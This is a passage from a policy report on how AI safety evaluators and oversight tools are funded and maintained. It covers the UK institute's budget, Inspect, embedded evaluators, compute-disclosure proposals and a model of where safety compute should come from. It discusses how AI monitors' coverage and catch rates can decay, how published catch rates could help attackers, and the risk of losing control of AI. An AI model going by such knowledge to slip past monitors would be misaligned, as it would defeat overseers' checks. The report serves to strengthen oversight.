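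The plan also does not ring-fence the money. DSIT calls its figures a guide and reserves the right to move money between programmes or take it from work that does not deliver. In 2025 the institute was a directorate of the department, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so ministers could reorganise it much as they would any other part of the civil service. Such structures can change quickly. By September 2026 the minister for AI was working from the Cabinet Office and a new department that combined business, trade and science, according to a letter published as House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The next spending review is due in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), and could reopen the later years of the plan.

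The main change to the institute's budget so far has been an increase. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October. If the government spread this evenly over the three financial years to March 2030, the annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million; over a longer period, the annual increase would be smaller. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the announcement to concern about the security incidents during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. Those incidents may have helped the institute get the money, but the budget may not grow in response to less visible problems, such as a test becoming too easy.

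Research money may also suit new work better than maintenance. DSIT lists the institute under research and development, which British government budgets mostly treat as capital. DSIT says its main budget for 2026/27 includes £15.2 billion for capital and £0.9 billion for day-to-day spending. British officials often find capital easier to get, so this classification may help the institute obtain money. But managers who have to justify spending as research may find it harder to defend paying an engineer to keep old tests working.

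The institute needs developers' cooperation as well as money, because it tests their models under access agreements. In September, the House of Commons committee asked the minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. If a developer refused access to a new model before release, the institute might be unable to test it in time, even with the necessary staff and machines.

### Inspect, the institute's free testing software

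The UK institute also maintains Inspect, a free program for running evaluations. An evaluator writes tasks, and Inspect gives them to a model, records what the model does and scores the result. DSIT calls Inspect an international reference point for AI evaluation, so a fault in the program could affect tests far outside the British government.

Inspect's documentation lists Meridian Labs, an American non-profit, as a joint creator with the institute. Arcadia Impact, a British charity, and Canada's Vector Institute helped to build a companion collection of ready-made tests. Both Inspect and the collection need regular changes, because AI companies change how other software connects to their models, and contributors find mistakes in old tests.

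DSIT's published plan gives one sum for the whole institute and no separate figure for Inspect. British taxpayers presumably pay for the institute's share of the maintenance, while its partners have their own funding. It is unclear how they split the maintenance or how many people have it as their main job. Inside the institute, maintenance has to compete with urgent tests of unreleased models.

The institute has a strong reason to maintain Inspect because it uses the program itself. If a change at an AI company broke Inspect's connection to a model, the institute's own testing would suffer. Google had no comparable need for Perspective API when it decided to close it. Inspect's code is also public, so other organisations could copy it and continue the work if the institute stopped. They would be less well protected if the institute repaired only the features it used.

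### A smaller American centre with yearly money

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work within NIST, the agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. Congress normally sets NIST's budget one year at a time. For 2024, it allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute, about an eighth of the £60 million a year planned for its British counterpart. CAISI's current spending and staff numbers are unclear.

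The joint tests suggest that a government can change direction quickly. The American institute was one of three leaders of the first exercise, in November 2024, and tested a model in 14 languages. In February 2025, soon after a new president took office, its only recorded role was to comment on the cyber security analysis. It took no part in the July exercise. Adan and colleagues do not explain the withdrawal, and new political priorities are a more likely cause than a shortage of money. Yearly budgets give a government more opportunities to turn such priorities into cuts, but a four-year plan gives only limited protection if ministers can revise it.

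CAISI also has to compete for resources inside NIST, as the vulnerability database did. A small testing centre could lose staff to other priorities without closing or formally ending any of its tests.

### Grants from governments and AI companies

The UK institute has several years of planned funding but funds other researchers by project. The UK government launched the institute's £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025. Individual awards were limited to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, the largest award would pay for two people for one year. That could be enough to build a useful test, but somebody else would have to take over maintaining it when the money ran out.

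The institute's Alignment Project offers larger sums. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports more than £27 million for about 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the total. Because OpenAI pays through a fund that the institute leads, it has less influence over individual researchers than if it paid them directly, but it could still decline to contribute to the next round.

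AI companies and charities also finance the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million for safety research and independent evaluations. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the organisation that first managed the fund announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The fund continued and chose new grantees. Its recipients therefore faced the risk that the body handling applications and payments would close, as well as the risk of losing a donor.

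In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) identify sustained funding from outside the AI industry as the most useful structural step towards independent monitoring. They reviewed research from several fields and interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. They propose an international team that would look for warning signs in public evidence, such as conversations with AI systems that users post online. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already does this and has documented hundreds of incidents.

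A company cannot stop this kind of monitoring by cancelling an evaluator's account, but Bollinger's group acknowledges that many of the most revealing records, such as companies' internal logs, are private. The group also suggests starting the new team with philanthropic money, which could run out but would keep the team independent of industry. Independent funding removes one reason for an evaluator to be lenient, but the evaluator can hire permanent staff only if the funding is committed for a long time.

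The British government has accepted a much larger contribution from AI companies for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab has £100 million of public money, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Its main purpose is to detect biological threats, so the credits are less of a conflict of interest than they would be for an institute that grades those companies' models. But if the lab builds its tools around the two companies' models and the credits end, it will have to pay for the models itself or rebuild the tools to use something cheaper.

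### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would have access to the company similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

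Resident staff who stay for a year can check whether oversight tools are being maintained, which an evaluator with a finished model and a few weeks cannot. They can see whether engineers retest a monitor after each release, whether alerts reach someone with time to read them, and whether a promised repair still works months later. Answering these questions requires checking the same tools repeatedly.

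Much depends on who pays the residents' salaries at each company, how long each agreement lasts, and how much notice either side must give to end it, none of which is publicly clear. Redaction and delay are also easier to judge in practice than from an agreement's wording. A short delay to let a company close a security hole does little harm, but a six-month delay could make a report on a monitor obsolete before anyone outside reads it.

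METR said in 2025 that it did not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it had accepted free access to models and computing credits. If that policy still applies, donors pay for the six residents' time and Anthropic benefits from their work for free. Anthropic would then have little financial influence over METR's staff, but METR would have to keep raising money while the arrangement lasted. The four organisations at OpenAI have different interests. Goodfire, for example, is a business whose investors in 2025 included Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor.

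Controlling an evaluator's access gives a company influence even if it pays the evaluator nothing. An evaluator who depends on the company for a desk, an account and the cooperation of staff may hesitate to write a report that could end the arrangement. Publication rights help only partly, because they protect a report the evaluator has already decided to write. A fixed term would help more, as would a rule that the company must publicly explain why it ended an arrangement early.

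### How bank examiners are paid

Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones all year. A bank that dislikes their findings cannot send them away, because the law gives them the right to examine it. METR's access to Anthropic comes from an agreement.

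The OCC also has more durable funding than most government evaluators. Banks pay it fees twice a year, based mainly on the size of their assets, and poorly rated banks pay a surcharge. It does not depend on an annual budget from Congress, so it can keep working through a government shutdown. Its income tends to grow as banks do, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's planned £60 million a year would have stayed the same however many models companies released.

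Fees create a different problem when a bank can choose its supervisor. Until 2011 American savings banks had their own federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which also relied on fees. Countrywide, a large lender, moved to the OTS from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) in 2007, so supervisors had reason to fear losing fees to each other. A US Senate investigation found that one bank, Washington Mutual, provided 12% to 15% of the OTS's revenue. Examiners repeatedly found serious problems there, but the OTS did little to force the bank to correct them. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the OTS.

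It is hard to tell how much of this leniency came from the fees. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues compared how federal and state supervisors rated the same state-chartered American banks, which the two took turns examining. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors charge fees to the banks they examine, but the researchers found no support for self-interest as the explanation. They attributed the difference to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources.

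Separating the fee from the examiner's income can weaken the incentive. The Federal Reserve, which also supervises large banks, charges the biggest groups for the cost of supervision but passes the money to the Treasury, so losing one of those banks would not directly reduce its budget. A government could similarly charge AI developers a compulsory fee and pay evaluators from a fund that no developer controls.

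The separation would matter more in AI than in banking because AI has so few leading developers. If five companies paid equal fees directly to one evaluator, each would supply 20% of its income, a larger share than Washington Mutual supplied to the OTS. Basing the fees on revenue or computing power would probably make the evaluator even more dependent on the largest company.

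## Proposals to fix and publish the share of compute spent on safety

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent AI researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A target like this means little if outsiders cannot see how a company spends its resources, and they could not see this for OpenAI's 20% pledge. Two proposals from late 2026 address parts of the problem. Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen describe how companies could record and publish their use of compute, and the economist Li Gan models where extra compute for safety should come from.

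### One week of figures from Anthropic

Anthropic has already published a partial account, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which covers how it divides its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these figures. Safety work took about 6% of its compute for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

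Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the estimate relies on best-effort labels for that one week. A week with an unusually large training run could give a quite different percentage.

Gan also uses figures from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. In the first half of the year, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If research made up 73% of the second-quarter total, the 6% of research spending for safety was roughly $240 million that quarter. The actual amount may well be lower, because the 73% includes free users and internal use.

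Anthropic's prospectus probably has no separate figure for safety. According to Gan, the company states there that it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Gan takes most of his figures on Anthropic from the prospectus, but he had to take the safety share from the one-week estimate.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic itself warns against reading too much into the 6% because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a leading model. This is especially true of upkeep, since an engineer who spends a week finding out why a monitor missed an attack may use almost no compute.

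Anthropic's figures on its monitors are more informative about upkeep, though they measure the monitors' activity rather than their success. In August its agents made more than a billion decisions, and a monitor that checks actions in advance blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors that read records afterwards flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a person. As with Perspective's scores, a fall in these numbers alone would not show whether the agents had improved or the monitors had got worse.

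Outsiders have tried to estimate safety effort without companies' help. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses an AI model to classify each company's publications by title. The results depend on what a company chooses to publish, and Google DeepMind's index of papers is hard to compare with the blog posts of OpenAI and Anthropic. The method would also miss nearly all upkeep, since people rarely write papers about tasks such as retuning an old monitor.

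### Logging every workload

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a much fuller account of compute use, meant to help verify that a company has slowed its capability research, or work that makes AI systems more powerful. The same records could also show how much compute goes to monitoring.

Each company would keep a database of everything its chips do. For every job, it would log the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. For research jobs, it would also log the owner's name, the code and data used, and links to any AI agents that started the job or that the job started. For customer work, it would log the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether any of that text was later used for training. For monitoring jobs, it would log a link to the workloads being checked.

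The company would then convert different chips into a common unit, estimate how much of its hardware was idle, and sort the jobs into categories using both AI and human judgement. It would publish the totals regularly, for example every two weeks, along with its methods, known discrepancies and likely error rate. An outside auditor would verify them.

Dean and Larsen give this example of a disclosure:

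| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the text later feeds training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

In this example, "other" research takes about 6% of all research compute, which happens to match Anthropic's figure for safety. The two measures differ because Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable as capability research, even if it also makes AI safer. This rule is sensible for verifying a slowdown, because a company could otherwise relabel useful capability work as safety. But under the same rule, a company could do a lot of valuable safety research and still report very little of it.

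### Why monitoring needs its own line

Monitors need enough compute to keep up with the traffic they check, while a research team can work with whatever it gets. If a company reported a single total for safety compute, it could start a large research project, let its monitors fall behind, and still report a higher figure than before.

A separate line lets readers compare monitoring with the activity it is meant to cover. In the example, the classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers does. Dean and Larsen also describe a company that has slowed its capability research, giving it 20% of compute, and uses 51% to serve customers. To keep the same ratio, that company would have to raise its classifiers' share from 4% to about 10%. A slowdown that moves chips from research to customers could therefore leave monitors short of compute unless someone increases their budget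 too.

The links from each monitoring job to the workloads it checks could be even more useful. An auditor could use them to calculate the share of all records that at least one monitor had read. To assess coverage, the auditor would also need to know how many bad actions the monitor catches in what it reads, which a compute log does not show.

The published categories are less complete than the logs. Dean and Larsen define safeguard classifiers as monitors that check for misuse, so it is unclear whether a company should also count monitors of its own agents. They put evaluations under internal use of AI, along with coding agents and some steps in training. A reader of the example therefore couldn't tell how much compute was used to test models.

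### How far auditors could trust the figures

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. The 6% figure is their estimate, not a result from a trial.

An error of 6% would be acceptable for checking whether capability research had fallen from about two thirds of compute to a fifth, but it might be far too large for checking a monitoring budget. If the 6% refers to the company's total compute, halving the classifiers' share from 4% to 2% would fall well within the margin of error. If it refers to each category separately, a 4% share would be accurate to about a quarter of a percentage point, which is easily enough to detect that cut.

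Executives could lie, or staff could conspire without their leaders' knowledge. Dean and Larsen also worry that companies could technically comply with a measure while defeating its purpose, for example by doing capability research on outside compute that their reports don't include, or by describing the research as something else. They want each report to state explicitly that the company is not doing these things, so that a company that cheats also has to make a false statement.

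They would also have companies describe about 30 projects classified as outside capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute in this group really went to capability research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. But the sample could easily miss work that uses little compute. If upkeep used 1% of the group's compute, the sample would have only a 26% chance of including any.

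Auditors may also be unable to publish what convinced them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Logs of code and training data would be at least as sensitive, so the public would probably see only percentages and an auditor's opinion of them.

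### Gan's model of who should give up the compute

A company that spends more compute on safety has to take that compute from customers or from capability research. Gan's model compares these two sources for one company, from the point where AI can automate coding to the point where AI outperforms the best human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

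Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over the period. Its monthly pace is

φ(*F*) × √(*x* × *K*)

where *x* is the share of compute for capability research, *K* is the company's total compute and φ measures how much a model at level *F* speeds up research. Because of the square root, halving *x* slows research only to 71% of its former pace. It delays the finish by 4.1 months, since the company's compute keeps growing in the meantime.

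Safety research builds up knowledge, *S*, which reduces all later danger. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning happens without dedicated compute, for example when the company studies models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of the safety share. Nearly tripling that share, from 5% to 14.8%, therefore speeds up learning by only 36%.

The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. The risk each month is

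[*h(F)* + *k(F)* × pace] × *e*⁻ˢ

Here *h* is the danger of spending a month with models at level *F*, and *k* is the danger that comes with each advance. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before stronger models arrive, but also means spending more months at each level. The monthly risks add up to a total, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*⁻ᴴ. At full speed, *H* is about 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

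A regulator tries to minimise this probability within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no advance in capability may be delayed by more than 12 months. The second limit represents the risk that a rival might overtake the company if delays were longer.

Under Gan's rule, the extra safety compute should come from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of the company's compute once development is finished. If they could use less, it should come from capability research. This is because slowing research delays the release of the research chips to customers. They lose a lot from the delay if they could use the chips immediately, and much less if the chips would stand idle.

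Gan finds that when customers can use all the freed compute, taking compute from them reduces danger by about a third more than taking it from research, for the same loss of service. When they can use none of it, taking compute from research has an advantage of about the same size.

The fall in risk from 75% to 51% comes from taking the extra compute only from customers and spending most of it early:

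| Plan | Safety share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75.0% |
| One constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| One change of share | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third, falling to 5% by halfway | 51.0% |

Early spending helps because the knowledge it produces protects against everything that comes later, and because customers lose less while models are weaker and the company has fewer chips. All three plans reduce service to customers by the same amount, so the difference of almost seven percentage points comes from timing alone.

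### Which of Gan's results depend on assumed values

The 75% starting risk is an assumption that Gan takes from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project's set of proposals for slowing AI development. The same example includes a judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40%. Gan interprets this as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to set how productive safety research is. The 51% therefore depends on two judgements and his interpretation of one of them, and he is clear that it is not a forecast. If the starting risk is 25%, the same kind of plan reduces it to about 14%.

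The starting risk does not affect whether the extra compute should come from customers or from research, but other assumptions can change the answer. If capability research takes more than 64% of compute, the extra compute should come from research, regardless of what customers could use later. The same is true if cutting research compute slows progress only slightly, or if customers value each additional unit of service much less than the one before. If research takes less than 42%, the extra compute should come from customers in both of Gan's cases.

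Gan concludes from Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 that the company should take extra safety compute from capability research. This is plausible but not certain, because the 73% not spent on paying customers includes serving free users. Anthropic is also unlikely to slow its research alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the prospectus to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators but will slow its research only if the rest of the industry does too.

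The most important assumption for upkeep is that safety knowledge never loses its value. Gan relaxes it in one test, where knowledge from the start of the period gives half as much protection by the end. With a constant safety share of 14.5%, the probability of catastrophe is 58% if knowledge lasts and 77% if it fades this way. If knowledge fades, the company would be at greater risk after nearly tripling its safety share than it would have been at its original share with knowledge that lasted. Fading also weakens the case for spending early, since the company would have to renew what it learned.

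Even in this test, methods fade regardless of what the company does. The company in the model cannot choose between discovering something new and keeping an old method effective, so Gan's results cannot show how it should divide the safety share between research and upkeep.

His model also assumes that a regulator can observe and enforce each use of compute, which is what Dean and Larsen hope to make possible, so accurate classification is very important. Gan tested fixed shares under 13 sets of assumptions about how safety research works. Where customers can use all the freed compute, a share fixed in advance did as well as the best informed choice whenever safety work did not also advance capability. When safety work did advance capability, the fixed share could leave the risk 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary.

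### What existing rules require

The European Union and California both have rules on how developers manage the most serious risks from AI, but neither sets the amount of resources that must go to safety work. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having their management oversee the allocation of resources, including staff, money and compute, to the people responsible for managing these risks. The resources must be appropriate to the risks. Signatories also commit to giving evaluation teams adequate compute, including enough to rerun tests.

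This is the closest either set of rules comes to protecting upkeep. If a company had no compute left to rerun its evaluations, a regulator could ask why it considered its budget adequate. But the company first decides what is appropriate, and without published figures nobody outside could compare its budget with other companies' budgets.

California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company assesses risks, applies safeguards and makes sure its staff carry out its plans. Companies must review it at least once a year. The law does not require them to report or reserve any particular amount of money, staff time or compute.

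Dean and Larsen propose that companies first put their compute disclosures in these frameworks, because publishing false figures there would carry a penalty. They want to move the disclosures to financial reports or a stricter regulation as soon as possible, because the penalty is small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. One percent of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 was about $56 million, so a $1 million fine would hardly deter a company that wanted to misreport one percentage point.

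A more recent commitment also specifies no amounts. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. Internal teams are to make sure the controls work, while outside auditors and a committee of each board check on them. As Gan notes, the accord reserves no compute for safety research.

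### How a company could meet its target and neglect its monitors

A fixed share is fairly simple to state, and it grows with the company, which OpenAI's fixed stock of chips would not have done. Its main weakness is that a company can use the share for whatever safety work it prefers. Managers have good reason to choose new research, because it produces results the company can announce.

Suppose a company must spend 7% of its compute on safety. The following invented report separates building new tools, running existing ones and upkeep:

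| | First quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for building | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Compute for running | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Compute for upkeep | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| **All safety compute** | **7.2%** | **8.1%** |
| Staff working on upkeep | 15 | 4 |
| Retested monitors after the latest model release | Yes | No |
| Share of agents' records that monitors read | 95% | 60% |
| Share of bad actions caught in those records | 94% | 80% |
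| **Coverage** | **89%** | **48%** |

The company met its target in both quarters and increased its safety share, but coverage fell by almost half. Its agents' workload grew faster than its total compute, so a constant 4% of compute was no longer enough to read all the records. Eleven people also moved from upkeep to a new project, and nobody retuned the monitors for the latest model.

Dean and Larsen's disclosure would give a careful reader some warning by showing that monitoring had not kept pace with the agents' work, but it would not reveal the lack of upkeep. A company would probably log retraining a classifier as research and a run on known cases as internal use or monitoring. Even if someone grouped these jobs under one heading, the fall from 0.2% to 0.1% would be too small for an audit with a 6% margin to detect reliably.

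A minimum share can still be useful. A company with no safety budget cannot maintain any oversight tools, and researchers may invent monitors that need less upkeep. A larger safety budget also gives managers less reason to move people off existing tools, though it does not stop them.

### A report that shows upkeep separately

A company could produce most of the invented report by adding two fields to Dean and Larsen's logs, one for the name of the oversight tool each job supports and one for whether the job builds, runs or maintains that tool. The company would also need to count staff, because upkeep depends more on people than on chips. A rough number of full-time workers would be enough, so engineers wouldn't have to fill in timesheets.

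Building would cover a new tool or a new function for an old one. Running would cover the compute used to read live records and the people who answer alerts. Upkeep would include retraining a monitor to do the same job on a new model. American accounting rules already draw a similar line between upgrades and maintenance, so finance departments have some practice with it. Some jobs will be hard to classify, and a company could label new research as upkeep to improve its figures.

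The report therefore also needs to include results. An auditor could collect new examples of bad behaviour after each model release, keep them secret from the team that runs the monitor, and measure how many the monitor catches. A company that merely relabelled research as upkeep would then report high spending on upkeep but a falling catch rate. A company that spent less because it had automated its upkeep could use the results to show that its monitor still worked.

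Publishing exact catch rates for each kind of attack could help attackers choose one that works. The auditor could receive the exact rates while the public saw a range, such as 90% to 95%, and the date of the last test. The date would help readers spot an outdated figure, for example if the company had released two models since the test and no longer used the one tested.

A legal minimum for upkeep, such as 0.2% of compute, would be a poor way to protect it, because the right amount varies with how much each new model changes and a company could meet the minimum by rerunning old tests. It would be better to require companies to retest every important monitor before a new model goes into wide use, and to repair or replace any that fall below a stated catch rate. Companies would then have to provide whatever staff and compute the work needed, and an auditor could check compliance from the test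 results and their dates.
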